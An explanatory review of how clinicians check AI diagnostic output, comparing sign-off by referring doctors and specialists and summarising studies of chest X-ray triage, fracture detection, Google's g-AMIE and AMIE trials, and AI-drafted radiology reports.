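# Clinician Review of AI Medical Diagnosis: Who Signs Off, How Guidelines Feed Back, and Who Is Liable

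## How an AI diagnosis reaches a patient, and who can check it

Medical diagnosis means finding out which condition explains a patient's symptoms, signs and test results. Artificial intelligence (AI) software now does part of this work by marking suspicious areas on X-rays and scans, drafting reports and, in some cases, communicating with patients directly. A clinician ordinarily reviews the software's output and either accepts it or overrides it by rejecting or changing it. A sign-off is a named clinician's recorded approval of a specific AI output before anyone acts on it. Doctors, regulators and researchers disagree about which clinician should sign off and how often sign-off catches mistakes, and some doubt that every task needs it.

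Clinicians see an AI output in one of three roles. A referring clinician, often a general practitioner (GP) or an emergency doctor, requests a test or a specialist's opinion. A reporting specialist, such as a radiologist for images or a pathologist for tissue, interprets the test and issues the formal report. A treating clinician decides on treatment and gives it.

### One chest X-ray, from request to treatment

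When a patient in England sees a GP about a cough that has lasted six weeks, the GP may request a chest X-ray. No AI output exists yet, and the GP has most of the available information about the patient: the history, examination findings, smoking habits and any relatives with cancer. The GP also has reason to expect a clear X-ray, because GPs request most of these X-rays to rule out lung cancer, according to NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI)-derived software to analyse chest X-rays for suspected lung cancer* (2023), guidance from the body that advises the National Health Service (NHS) on new technologies. At this point the GP can still decide against the X-ray, or refer the patient to a specialist whatever it shows.

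*AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes the next steps at five NHS hospital trusts in the LungIMPACT trial, which included 93,326 GP-requested X-rays. A radiographer takes the image. Software called qXR analyses it in the cloud and returns it to the hospital's picture archive with the suspect areas marked and a list of abnormalities. In this patient's case, it marks a nodule, a small round spot in the lung. The radiographer can also flag the image on their own judgement, which sometimes leads to a same-day CT scan, a far more detailed image of the lungs.

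Then a radiologist or a reporting radiographer (a radiographer trained to interpret images) opens the X-ray and can see the AI's marks. This reporter can also use information from outside the image. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Integrating image analysis artificial intelligence with radiology reporting workflows (RIS and PACS)*, a 2026 consultation draft, lists symptoms, earlier images, blood tests and tissue results. Earlier images matter a good deal because NICE's committee heard that chest X-ray software could not compare a new film with an old one. A radiologist who sees from an old film that a spot has not changed in ten years can conclude that it is probably a scar, but the software will still mark it. The reporter can dismiss the mark, confirm it and recommend a CT, or report something that the software missed.

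The GP receives the report. The AI's marks normally stay in the radiology department's own systems, so the GP may never learn of a mark that the reporter dismissed. The GP can still act despite a reassuring report, and Woznitza and colleagues found that some patients had CTs after a normal X-ray because their risk remained high.

If the report confirms the nodule, England's lung cancer pathway calls for a CT within 72 hours and then an appointment at a specialist clinic. The chest physician there has the CT and can examine the patient and consult a team of other specialists, so the mark on the X-ray hardly matters by then. The physician can call off a biopsy, an operation or a course of drugs.

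On this route, a false positive goes through more checks than a false negative. If the AI flags disease that is not there, the reporter, the CT and the chest physician can each catch the error before it leads to treatment, although the patient may still go through the scan and the worry. If the AI misses disease that is there and the reporter misses it too, the chest physician never sees the patient and so cannot catch the error.

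The same thing happens when the software is right and the reporter overrides it. Doctors diagnosed lung cancer in 558 people in the trial. The median time to diagnosis was 38 days for the 450 whose X-ray both the software and the reporter had called abnormal, and 106 days for the 53 whose X-ray the software had called abnormal and the reporter normal. These figures give an idea of how long a patient can wait after a normal report. They don't show that reporters dismissed 53 correct diagnoses, because "abnormal" covered any finding, and Woznitza and colleagues made the comparison after the fact and knew of only a few cases in which the reporter had definitely erred.

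The three roles do not always belong to three people. An emergency doctor requests the X-ray, often looks at it before any radiologist has, and treats the patient based on what it shows. The referring and treating clinician are then the same person, and the formal report may arrive after the treatment. A dermatologist who photographs a mole, reads the image and removes the mole does both the reporting and the treating. GPs become treating clinicians again when an X-ray shows something minor. Expert reviewers in LungIMPACT put 3,077 X-rays in that group, all of which the software and the report had disagreed on. The American College of Radiology (ACR) applies its practice parameter on imaging AI to everyone who interprets AI output or acts on it, so it covers referring doctors who rely on a flag as well as radiologists.

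### What the software hands over

How much a clinician has to check depends on the form of the AI's output. A triage flag only moves an image up the reporting queue. In LungIMPACT, the flag cut the median time to a report from 47 hours to 34 but did not significantly change the time to CT or to diagnosis. A marked finding is an outline or a label on the image, such as "nodule". A diagnosis names the disease. A drafted report puts findings, interpretation and advice into finished prose, and the Royal College of Radiologists wants radiologists to verify any report written by a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots).

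A conversation with a patient is harder to check than any of these, because the error may lie in a question that the system never asked. A clinician can review the case asynchronously, after the system has finished with the patient and before its advice goes out. Other conversations involve no clinician. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) expects that clinicians will encounter patients who have their own AI health applications.

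One product can produce several of these outputs. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* (Bramley, Sharman and colleagues, 2026) examines a system in Greater Manchester with two separate intended uses. An intended use is the maker's stated purpose, users and patients for a device. In one, the system draws overlays and labels for the clinician. In the other, it runs in the background and gives the reporter a priority level with no marks on the image, so a radiologist cannot readily override the finding behind it.

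The Manchester study also reports the two standard measures of accuracy, sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the test flags, or true positives ÷ (true positives + false negatives). Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the test does not flag, or true negatives ÷ (true negatives + false positives). The system can detect 124 different findings, and each hospital has to choose which of them make an X-ray a priority. With 18 findings on the list, sensitivity for lung cancer was 90.8% and specificity was 90.0%. With 41, sensitivity rose to 97.3% and specificity fell to 62.7%. A panel of clinicians chose 32, which gave a sensitivity of 95.9% and a specificity of 79.1%.

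Those percentages still imply many false alarms. The team assumed that 1% of its 13,802 GP-requested X-rays, or 138, showed a detectable cancer. The panel's list would then flag 132 of the cancers, miss 6 and produce 2,855 false alarms, so a reporter would read about 23 flagged X-rays for each cancer found. The reported sensitivity is also probably too high, because Bramley and colleagues measured it only on cancers for which the original X-ray report had already described an abnormality. At least one author was affiliated with the system's maker.

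Accuracy figures also depend on who decides the right answer. LungIMPACT used expert radiology review, and by that standard 5,783 of the software's nodule marks were false positives. Doctors later diagnosed lung cancer in 150 of those cases, though some of these patients may have had another abnormality that was included in the report. The trial's sensitivity and specificity for nodules, 0.79 and 0.78, come only from X-rays where the software's findings differed from the report's in some way, so they are not comparable with the Manchester figures.

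Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own judgement or the evidence should have led one to reject it. NICE's committee was concerned about one form of this bias, in which clinicians are less likely to notice an abnormality in an image if they know the software has classified it as normal.

### What a sign-off consists of

Three things make up a sign-off: what the screen showed the clinician, what the clinician approved, and what the hospital recorded.

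The Royal College of Radiologists asks for AI software to mark the area, name the abnormality, and declare every abnormality it looked for, with its sensitivity and specificity for each. The list is useful because a clear result doesn't rule out a disease that the software never looked for. The college also wants the AI to finish before the radiologist starts, which makes its results available from the beginning of the reading. For trainees, it prefers marks on a layer that can be switched off, so that they form their own opinion before seeing the AI's. This is meant to reduce the risk of anchoring on the AI's answer, which also affects experienced radiologists.

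A radiologist who signs a report approves the report rather than the AI's output. In LungIMPACT, the report and the AI's output differed on at least one finding in 30.3% of X-rays. When the AI drafts the report, there is almost no distinction between the two, because the signed text is the AI's wording unless the radiologist has changed it.

The record is the least detailed part of the process. Under the college's draft, the AI's findings go into the picture archive and the radiology information system, the database the department uses to manage bookings and reports. The draft provides fields there for abnormalities and urgent alerts, but none for whether the radiologist agreed with them, or why not. Anyone who wanted to know would have to compare the AI's findings with the signed report afterwards, as the LungIMPACT reviewers did for 26,505 X-rays. In the college's view, the radiologist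 is still legally responsible for the interpretation, with or without AI.

### Approval, supervision and no review

The timing of a clinician's check also varies. *AI Supports Better Decisions. Humans remain responsible*, a diagram from the American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA), distinguishes three arrangements. With a human in the loop, a clinician approves the output before any action. With a human on the loop, the AI acts by itself while a person supervises and steps in if necessary. With the human out of the loop, the AI is autonomous, meaning that it decides and acts without anyone reviewing the case.

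The line between approval and supervision can blur in practice. *Learning to Compress Time-to-Control* (2026), a proposal for AI in the care of chronic disease, includes a route on which the system shows the clinician a recommended action and proceeds if the clinician doesn't answer within a set time. The engineer Thomas Sheridan's older ten-level scale of automation, which *Exploring trends and autonomy levels of adaptive business intelligence in healthcare* summarises, puts action subject to approval at level 5 and action after a limited time for a veto at level 6. The difference matters most when clinicians are busy, because at level 6 a clinician who never opens the message has in effect agreed.

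*From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) offers a five-level scale for clinical software, from A0 to A4. The level depends mainly on the system's authority, meaning whether it can carry out an action and whether a person must first authorise that action for the particular patient. For the chest X-ray, the levels would be roughly as follows.

| Level | Name | On the chest X-ray route |
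|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | Software brings up the patient's earlier films and the referral criteria for suspected lung cancer |
| A1 | Advisory decision support | Software marks a nodule, and the radiologist decides what to report |
| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | Software fills in a CT request, which goes nowhere until a clinician approves it for this patient |
| A3 | Bounded delegated action | Software issues the report on clearly normal films, within set limits, and no clinician reads them |
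| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | No close equivalent, since the level concerns managing care and not reading one image |

The step from A2 to A3 removes the sign-off. None of the chest X-ray products that NICE assessed had approval for autonomous diagnosis, so in that setting A3 remained a proposal. *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (Jia, Evans and Porter, 2025) argues that the AI should act alone on a defined subset of cases and support the clinician on the rest.

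Liu and Liu classify a task and its action within a workflow, not a product, so the same triage software can operate at different levels. Marking a nodule is A1. Reordering the reporter's list looks more like A3, because the software does it without anyone's approval, even though a radiologist will eventually read every film. Liu and Liu hold that A1 or A2 may remain the right level, so hospitals need not aim higher, and they do not claim to have shown that delegated action is safe.

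People disagree about who should check an AI diagnosis and whether a clinician's check is enough. Some would assign the check to the referring clinician, or whoever sees the patient first, because that person knows the patient and may have to act on the result. Others would assign it to the specialist who reports the test or treats the disease, because that person is best able to recognize a wrong reading. A third group thinks no clinician's sign-off is a reliable safeguard, and that safety has to come from testing, monitoring and limits on the system, with no case review at all for some tasks. These groups disagree about whether spotting a wrong output takes knowledge of the patient or skill with the test, whether a clinician who has seen the AI's answer can still judge independently of it, and whether there are enough clinicians to check the results carefully.

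## The case for review by the referring or first-contact clinician

The main argument for having the first clinician check the AI's output is that they usually have information about the patient that the software lacks. This information matters because the same output can be probably right for one patient and probably wrong for another. An emergency doctor who opens an AI-marked X-ray has already examined the injury and asked how the patient fell, and a GP may have known the patient for years. The software usually works only from the image or what the patient typed into a chat.

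The figures in *Prospective Diagnostic Accuracy and Technical Feasibility of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Rib Fracture Detection* give an idea of the size of the effect. Researchers at MacKay Memorial Hospital ran rib-fracture software in the background on 23,251 chest X-rays from the emergency department, where it had no influence on care. Sensitivity was 74.5% and specificity was 93.3%, yet only 24.2% of the software's flags were correct. Few of the patients had a broken rib (about 2.8%, working back from the other figures), so false alarms outnumbered real fractures. Among people with a chest injury, 10% to 15% have one. If 15% of a group had a fracture and the software performed equally well on them, the share of correct flags would be:

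(0.745 × 0.15) ÷ (0.745 × 0.15 + 0.067 × 0.85) ≈ 66%

A clear result would also be less reassuring in the injured group. The chance of a fracture after a clear result was about 0.8% across the hospital's X-rays, but would be about 4.6% in that group. A doctor who has examined the patient knows which figure is closer to that patient's risk.

The first clinician also sees the patients whom the AI clears, while a specialist further along the route may never meet them. Someone often has to decide whether a patient goes home before the radiologist's report is ready. The rib-fracture software took a median of 10.6 seconds, while the radiologist's report took 3.3 hours. A doctor who checks the AI's result in the meantime can spare the patient a needless scan or referral after a false alarm, or stop someone from leaving with an untreated fracture that the AI missed.

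### g-AMIE: an AI interview that waits for a physician

Google researchers have built and tested a system in which a generalist checks the AI's work, although their reasons have more to do with responsibility than with knowledge of the patient. Diagnosis and treatment are regulated, and a licensed professional has to answer for them. Primary care physicians, the US counterpart of GPs, already oversee nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who see patients with varying degrees of independence. The researchers wanted a similar arrangement for AI.

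*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes "guardrailed" AMIE, or g-AMIE, a version of AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), which interviews patients by text chat using a large language model. g-AMIE can take a patient's history but must not give individual medical advice, which has to wait for a physician. Such advice includes any diagnosis based on the patient's own symptoms, history or results, and any treatment, test, referral or lifestyle change recommended for that patient.

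The interview has three phases. In the first, g-AMIE asks about the main complaint, other symptoms and relevant personal history, and updates a summary before each reply. It moves on once it has enough information for a first differential diagnosis, a list of conditions that might explain the symptoms. In the second, it asks questions that help distinguish between those conditions and revises the list as the patient answers. In the third, it gives the patient a summary to correct, takes any remaining questions and explains that a physician will receive the transcript. The first two phases have a limited number of turns.

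A separate component, the guardrail agent, screens every reply before the patient sees it. Vedadi and colleagues didn't think instructing the interviewer to withhold advice would be enough, because worried patients press for a diagnosis and a model trained to be helpful may give one. The guardrail agent works from a detailed definition of individual advice and many examples. It rewrites any reply in which it detects advice, making at most three attempts per turn. When one patient asked whether the problem could be cancer, g-AMIE acknowledged the worry but declined to discuss specific possibilities.

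After the chat, a third component writes a SOAP note, which follows a long-established format for medical records. The letters stand for subjective (what the patient reports), objective (measurements and examination findings), assessment (the likely diagnosis and the alternatives) and plan (the next steps). The component writes the four parts in that order, then drafts a message to the patient.

The physician reviews the case on a screen called the clinician cockpit, which Vedadi and colleagues designed with ten outpatient doctors. The screen shows the transcript on the left, the note in the middle and the draft message on the right. The physician can edit the note and the message but not the transcript. Approving the message releases the diagnosis and plan to the patient. If the physician thinks there is too little evidence, they can instead send a standard message that arranges a follow-up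 consultation. If the physician never opens the case, nothing is sent to the patient.

### What the simulated trial found

Vedadi and colleagues tested the arrangement on 60 invented cases. An actor played each patient three times, once with g-AMIE, once with a primary care physician who had recently entered independent practice, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Like g-AMIE, the human interviewers had to withhold advice and write the same kinds of notes and messages. Twenty primary care physicians with more experience then acted as overseers, without knowing whether a person or the AI had done the interview. Independent physicians rated the results.

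| Measure | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Primary care physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviewer withheld individual advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| First-listed diagnosis correct, as scored by an AI model | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Overseer approved the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Evaluators rated the overall result favourably after oversight | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |
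| Overseer's edits improved the diagnosis | 6.7% | 16.7% | 20.0% |

The last row casts doubt on the overseer's value as a safeguard, because the overseers' edits improved g-AMIE's diagnoses in 4 of the 60 cases and made them worse in 13. Vedadi and colleagues point out that some of this may be regression towards the mean, since a good draft has more room to get worse than better. The overseers reliably corrected details that g-AMIE had made up, and their edits tended to improve its advice on follow-up. But their edits also tended to make its choice of tests worse, and the evaluators thought that overseers had failed to edit the message to the patient appropriately in 43.3% of cases.

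Reviewing a g-AMIE case took about 40% less of a physician's time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier AMIE study, though comparing separate studies gives only a rough estimate. Reviews of g-AMIE's cases took slightly longer than reviews of the human interviewers' cases, probably because g-AMIE's notes were longer. Overseers found the reading and editing hard work.

The trial probably understates how well doctors interview. Doctors learn to connect their questions to a diagnosis and to tell patients what they think, and these doctors had no training in withholding their opinions or consulting by text. Actors are easier to interview than patients, because each works from a prepared case with a known diagnosis. The system ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is older than the models in AMIE's later clinic study. Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the work.

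The trial's main limitation as a test of the argument from patient context is that the overseers never met the patients. They had the same transcript as the AI, with no medical records or physical examination, and in interviews they wanted easier ways to contact the patient directly. Because the trial tested generalists who didn't know the patients, it doesn't show how well a GP would do with the patient in the room.

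### AMIE with real patients

A later study came closer to that situation. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, recruited 100 adults who had booked urgent appointments at a primary care clinic in Boston. Each patient chatted with AMIE up to five days before the appointment. This version did tell patients about possible diagnoses, as topics to discuss at the appointment, so a physician watched every chat live and could stop it. No supervisor needed to stop a chat, but they stepped in with a comment three times, once because AMIE had described a past operation as a future one.

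The clinician at the appointment was supposed to receive the transcript and a summary, and could examine the patient and look up the records. That clinician was not always the patient's usual doctor, so "knowing the patient" often meant only having examined them and read their chart.

The researchers reviewed the charts eight weeks later to establish a final diagnosis for the 98 patients who had kept their appointments. AMIE had listed that diagnosis, or something very close, in 88 cases and had put it first in 55. No test had confirmed the final diagnosis for 52 patients, so some of those matches rest on a clinician's judgement. Physicians who didn't know the source of each plan found no significant difference between AMIE and the clinicians in the quality of the diagnoses or in the safety and appropriateness of the plans, but they rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and more cost-effective.

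Brodeur and colleagues think that the clinicians' extra information helped produce this gap. AMIE had no access to the records and couldn't examine anyone, so it was reasonable for it to keep more possibilities open and suggest more tests. This is the best evidence here for the argument from patient context, but it is indirect because the clinicians never saw AMIE's plans and so could not correct them. They may also have had AMIE's transcript, which makes it hard to separate what they already knew from what they learned from the chat.

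Clinicians also have to read the material before they can check it. In 16 of the 60 surveys they returned (27%), clinicians said they hadn't had a chance to read the transcript or summary before the appointment. Staff had to store each transcript securely and then email it, so a better connection to the clinic's record system might fix much of this. When a resident (a doctor still in training) saw the patient, staff sent the transcript to the resident but not to the attending physician who oversaw the plan. Clinicians who had read the material found it helpful in 75% of cases. In interviews, some said they spent less of the visit gathering information and more verifying what the patient had told AMIE.

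The study had no comparison group and took place in a single clinic. It excluded emergencies, pregnant patients, people with mental health complaints and anyone without a laptop or desktop computer. Schaekermann and Chen (2026), in *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*, announced a larger US trial with the healthcare provider Included Health that will compare conversational AI with standard practice. Google has since launched the trial. A separate version of AMIE, described in *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, uses clinical guidelines to manage illness over several visits, but it has been compared with doctors only in simulated cases.

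### Fractures in emergency care

In emergency care, the nurse or doctor who requested the X-ray often treats the patient before the formal report arrives, so they make the first check even if nobody has planned for it. A radiologist or reporting radiographer should issue the report before the patient leaves, but NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to help detect fractures on X-rays* (2025) records that reports can take days or weeks. Clinicians miss or delay the diagnosis of perhaps 3% to 10% of fractures. Delay can do lasting damage, and a wrist that has begun to heal in the wrong position after two weeks may need a different operation.

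NICE provisionally allowed the NHS to use four AI tools for this purpose: BoneView, RBfracture, Rayvolve and TechCare Alert. It limited a fifth, qMSK, to research because it found no study comparing clinicians' readings with and without it. The companies behind the four tools have two years to gather evidence on matters such as missed fractures, treatment changes and referrals. They must confirm every year that this work is going ahead, or NICE may withdraw its guidance. The tools also need regulatory and NHS approval, and hospitals may use them only for the patients and body parts they were designed for.

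Each hospital also needs a clear protocol for disagreements between the clinician and the software. NICE's committee suggested that clinicians could read the X-ray before looking at the AI's result, which might keep them from relying on it too much or overlooking problems other than fractures. UK radiation rules still require a trained person to evaluate the image. The committee considered the clinical risk low partly because a clinician still decides on treatment and the formal report still follows. Its approval therefore doesn't support replacing the specialist's check with the first clinician's.

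In accuracy studies that NICE reviewed, clinicians found more fractures when they used AI software. Emergency physicians found 61% of fractures without BoneView and 74% with it. Sensitivity rose from 74% to 83% in a study of RBfracture, and from 79% to 94% in one of Rayvolve. None of the key studies found a fall in specificity. But most of the studies used old X-rays, which the readers interpreted without access to the patient, the history or the case notes. NICE's clinical experts expected unaided clinicians to do better in practice than they did in the studies. If they are right, the studies leave out much of what the first clinician contributes and overstate how useful the software would be on a real shift.

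Results from working hospitals fit that suspicion but don't settle it. *Artificial intelligence for pediatric fracture detection* (Deffaa, Pape and colleagues, 2026) covered 667 children who came to a Leipzig hospital outside normal hours. Junior doctors had the software on alternate days, except when technical faults made it unavailable. Specialists reviewed every X-ray the next day and revised the junior doctor's diagnosis in 8.6% of cases without AI and 5.7% with it. The study was too small to rule out chance, as the 95% confidence interval ran from a 63% reduction in the risk of revision to a 19% increase. Mistakes that changed treatment were rare, with eight among 405 children without AI and one among 262 with it.

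*Fracture Detection on Bone Radiographs* reports an even smaller difference for orthopaedic doctors working shifts without a radiologist on site. The hospital recalled 0.22% of patients before it introduced BoneView and 0.18% afterwards, which again could be due to chance. Both hospitals recalled few patients to begin with, so the rates couldn't fall by much. A small minor injuries unit with less experienced staff might gain more.

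*Systematic assessment of the medical utility of radiology and diagnostic Artificial Intelligence* (Novak, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that should give a better answer. Emergency departments and minor injuries units in four NHS trusts are switching RBfracture on and off in alternate months, with the starting order set at random. The main outcome is the share of patients who have an unnecessary contact with the health service, such as a repeat visit after a missed fracture or a fracture clinic appointment for a bone that isn't broken. An early check is meant to prevent such contacts. The trial began recruiting in January 2026, and the protocol, published in August, contains no results. The trial will show whether AI helps the first clinician, but not whether that clinician is a better reviewer than a specialist, because in both arms the first clinician reads the X-ray and a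 specialist reports it.

### Can a generalist judge a specialist's output?

The main objection to review by the first clinician is that they may not be skilled enough to tell whether the AI is right. Novak and colleagues note that resident doctors and nurse practitioners often make the first reading, in busy departments where senior help is unreliable, especially at night. *AI-Assisted Fracture Detection in Orthopedic and Trauma Imaging*, a review of the field, adds that fracture software working alone often outperforms non-specialist readers, although its benefit varies by setting. A reviewer who is worse than the software at reading X-rays could easily reject a correct finding. Results from Leipzig hint at this, since the software alone was right in 95.1% of cases and the junior doctors using it in 93.9%, although the two figures come from different sets of patients.

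The reply is that the first clinician only has to check whether the output fits the patient, which takes different skills from repeating the specialist's reading. If the software marks a fracture in a wrist, the doctor can press on that bone and ask how hard the fall was. If the patient feels no pain there, the mark may be an old injury or a false alarm. If the software marks nothing on an image of a leg but the patient can't put any weight on it, the doctor can order a CT scan or treat the leg as broken until the report arrives. NICE's experts described a similar practice for hips, where doctors usually request a CT or MRI scan before surgery on an uncertain fracture.

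This reply works better for images than for conversations. A doctor using fracture software has also examined the patient, so they can check the result against evidence the software didn't have. A g-AMIE overseer has only the interview that produced the diagnosis, and a wrong diagnosis can fit an incomplete interview perfectly. The system's confidence doesn't help either, since Brodeur and colleagues found that AMIE became more confident as a conversation went on, whether or not its final list contained the right diagnosis.

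That may also be why the overseers' edits improved g-AMIE's diagnoses so little. They couldn't check a diagnosis against the patient, so they could only make their own from the same text, which is where a generalist is most likely to do worse than the AI. A reviewer who could see the patient, or at least phone with a question, might have done better, but the trial didn't test this.

Knowing the patient is also less useful when a disease has not yet caused distinctive symptoms. A GP can't tell from a six-week cough whether a pale spot on a chest X-ray is a nodule or a blood vessel seen end-on, and a patient with either may feel well. The GP can send a high-risk patient for a CT scan, but only someone who can read the X-ray can judge whether the AI was right about the spot.

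## The case for review by the specialist who reports or treats

The main argument for specialist review is that a specialist can reach a diagnosis without the AI. A radiologist can read the whole X-ray and then compare that reading with the software's marks. A surgeon or chest physician can examine the patient and order another test. Specialists also know which harmless things look like disease, because they have seen many old scars and blood vessels that resemble nodules. The treating specialist is the last to review the diagnosis, and can still cancel an operation, withhold a drug or keep a patient in hospital if the diagnosis doesn't fit.

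A specialist may also notice problems unrelated to the AI's finding. In its draft reporting standards, the Royal College of Radiologists expects whoever reports a scan to review the other organs visible on it and to judge whether the image is good enough for a diagnosis. Most GPs aren't trained to do either, and software built to find one disease won't flag others.

Specialists do disagree with the software when they review its findings. In *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* (Sridharan, Png and colleagues, 2026), eight radiologists at a Singapore hospital reported 1,054 chest X-rays using software that listed its findings for them to accept or reject. They removed at least one finding in 46.7% of cases, and in 3.1% they added something the software had not flagged. They agreed with the software about nodules in 78.2% of cases and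 about pneumothorax (collapsed lung) in 99.1%.

These radiologists clearly didn't approve everything they saw. But Sridharan and colleagues didn't check whether the radiologists were right, and a specialist can wrongly reject a correct finding, as the expert reviewers in LungIMPACT may have done with some nodule marks.

### What 18 radiologists wanted to keep

Chupetlovska, Georganta and colleagues (2026), in *From resistance to reliance*, interviewed 18 radiologists from a cancer institute in Amsterdam and a hospital in Zurich, all of whom had used AI in clinical work or research. Fifteen stressed the need for human oversight. They wanted to keep the final decision because they thought radiology requires context, clinical reasoning and experience that AI can't fully reproduce, however accurate it is. One worry was that software focused on a single task would miss an unexpected finding, such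 as a rectal cancer visible on a prostate scan.

Several of the radiologists opposed sending AI results straight to clinicians or patients because they thought it could cause needless anxiety and unwarranted follow-up procedures. These harms come mainly from false alarms. A false all-clear could do more damage, because a GP who receives one may have no reason to ask for another opinion.

Nine of the 18 said they would take full responsibility for an AI-related error. Four thought that developers or producers should be accountable, particularly if the AI worked without supervision, and four were unsure. A radiologist who expects to be held responsible for a report has a strong reason to check it, even though the courts may assign responsibility differently.

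The interviews are better evidence of why radiologists want control than of whether that control protects patients. The sample was small, and people interested in AI were probably more likely to volunteer. Radiologists also have a professional stake in keeping control, although only four mentioned the risk of losing jobs.

They wanted speed as well as control, and all 18 said the time a tool took or saved would affect whether they used it. Two said that even very high accuracy wouldn't make up for a serious delay. Seven worried that radiologists would come to depend on AI, especially when screening normal images or working under time pressure. Chupetlovska and colleagues see a paradox in how a heavy workload makes AI more attractive but careful oversight harder.

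### Who should receive the AI's result first

The Royal College of Radiologists, in its consultation draft on AI and reporting, expects radiologists to keep issuing the report, which should give a tentative diagnosis, possible alternatives and advice on what to do next. A label such as "nodule" gives a GP much less to act on. The college also argues that radiologists understand the limits of algorithms and will often challenge them.

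AI may detect something urgent, such as bleeding in the brain, before anyone has reported the scan. The college would prefer the system to move that scan up the radiologist's list, so that the radiologist can read it sooner and decide whether to send an urgent alert. An emergency doctor then doesn't have to judge the AI's warning alone.

US radiologists have objected to leaving out the specialist even when the AI finds nothing wrong. Ridley's *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI*, an older news report, describes how the American College of Radiology and the Radiological Society of North America jointly asked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the US, to wait before creating a regulatory route for autonomous radiology AI. The request covered software that identifies normal examinations or rules out critical diseases. One reason they gave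 was a lack of research-based criteria for ensuring that such software would work across different hospitals.

The Royal Australian and New Zealand College of Radiologists has asked its members to supervise AI closely, according to AuntMinnie's *RANZCR urges radiology AI oversight*. A 2024 statement from the European Society of Radiology and several other societies leaves more room for autonomy. It suggests ways to assess whether a tool might be suitable for autonomous use, according to Imaging Technology News (2024). Better evidence could therefore answer most of these objections for a particular tool and task.

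Health services can also have reasons to delay results that a specialist has already checked. NHS England's *Guidance on patient digital notification of diagnostic imaging reports* recommends releasing imaging reports to patients automatically four weeks after formal verification. The delay reduces the risk that patients will see early results before they have a final diagnosis. The guidance isn't about AI, but the radiologists in Amsterdam and Zurich raised a similar concern. This concern is a weaker reason to withhold a result from a referring doctor, who can put it in context and may need to act on it.

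### Editing a report that the AI has drafted

Generative AI changes what the specialist has to check. When software marks a possible nodule, the radiologist checks that mark and reads the rest of the image. A report drafted by generative AI contains many claims, including that certain abnormalities are absent. The radiologist has to compare each sentence with the image, look for anything the draft leaves out, and correct wording that makes a finding sound more or less certain than it is.

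In *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025) studied this process at a US health system with 12 hospitals. The model received the new X-ray, an earlier one for comparison, the reason for the examination and the radiologist's name. It wrote a draft in a median of three seconds, which the radiologist could edit in their usual reporting software before signing.

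Huang and colleagues compare reviewing an AI draft to a senior radiologist correcting a trainee's report. But a senior radiologist can ask a trainee what they saw, and may know which mistakes that trainee tends to make. The radiologists in the study changed the drafts a good deal, with a median equivalent to 31 word changes per 100 words for chest X-rays and 63 for other X-rays. Some of those changes were probably stylistic.

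Reassuring sentences can be particularly hard to check. Huang and colleagues also tested whether the drafts could identify unexpected collapsed lungs (pneumothorax) that needed urgent attention, without showing the alerts to clinicians. Among 97,651 X-rays, the system flagged 24 of the 33 cases that met the criteria. In the other nine, the draft stated that there was no significant pneumothorax, so a radiologist who read only the draft would have had no warning. The radiologist had described eight of these nine as small, suspected or uncertain.

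### The drafting tools now before regulators

Two companies announced in 2026 that the FDA had given their chest X-ray drafting tools Breakthrough Device Designation. The designation gives a company closer contact with the FDA and priority in its review. It does not authorise the company to sell the device, as an article on Mondaq points out. Both tools were still investigational when the companies made their announcements.

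The first was Cognita CXR, in March. Mosaic Clinical Technologies, which owns Cognita and belongs to the largest radiology practice in the US, describes it as a system that drafts findings for a radiologist to review and finalise. In preliminary results from its own testing, the company reports that radiologists using the system worked 18% more efficiently and detected up to 16% to 65% more of certain significant findings.

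Aidoc (2026) announced the designation of its tool, First Read, in June. The designation covers four life-threatening findings, but a spokesperson told Healthcare Dive that the company expects the tool to draft reports on more than 100 findings. A radiologist would still have to sign each report. Aidoc lists errors, inconsistencies and automation bias as known risks of using generative AI for reporting.

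Other companies have followed. *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), a November press release, describes another investigational drafting tool and notes that only 16% of devices with this designation have received FDA marketing authorisation. In the European Union, a2z Radiology AI has obtained certification for software that detects 182 findings on CT scans and helps draft reports. The company still expects a physician to review the complete scan independently.

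Tools like these weaken one part of the argument from specialist skill. Software that covers 182 findings is less likely to overlook a second disease than software that looks for a single finding. A specialist is still needed to catch findings outside the list and to decide which of several abnormalities explains the patient's illness.

### Does editing save time without losing accuracy?

Of the studies here, Huang and colleagues' is the largest to test generative drafts in live care. It compared 11,980 X-rays reported using drafts to the same number that the same radiologists had reported earlier. In *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had junior radiologists at three Chinese hospitals report X-rays from 296 patients. For each patient, one junior worked from an AI draft and another without it,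 and a senior radiologist then produced the final report.

The Singapore study used a simpler draft, which the software assembled from the findings the radiologist accepted. *NV-Reason-CT* (2026) extends the idea to CT scans, using reporting times that the radiologists supplied themselves.

| Study | Time without AI | Time with AI | Quality or accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 189.2 seconds | 159.8 seconds | No difference in accuracy found |
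| Bai and colleagues | 147.6 seconds | 120.6 seconds | Mean quality score rose from 4.12 to 4.36 |
| Sridharan and colleagues | 2 minutes (median) | 32 seconds (median) | Accuracy not measured |
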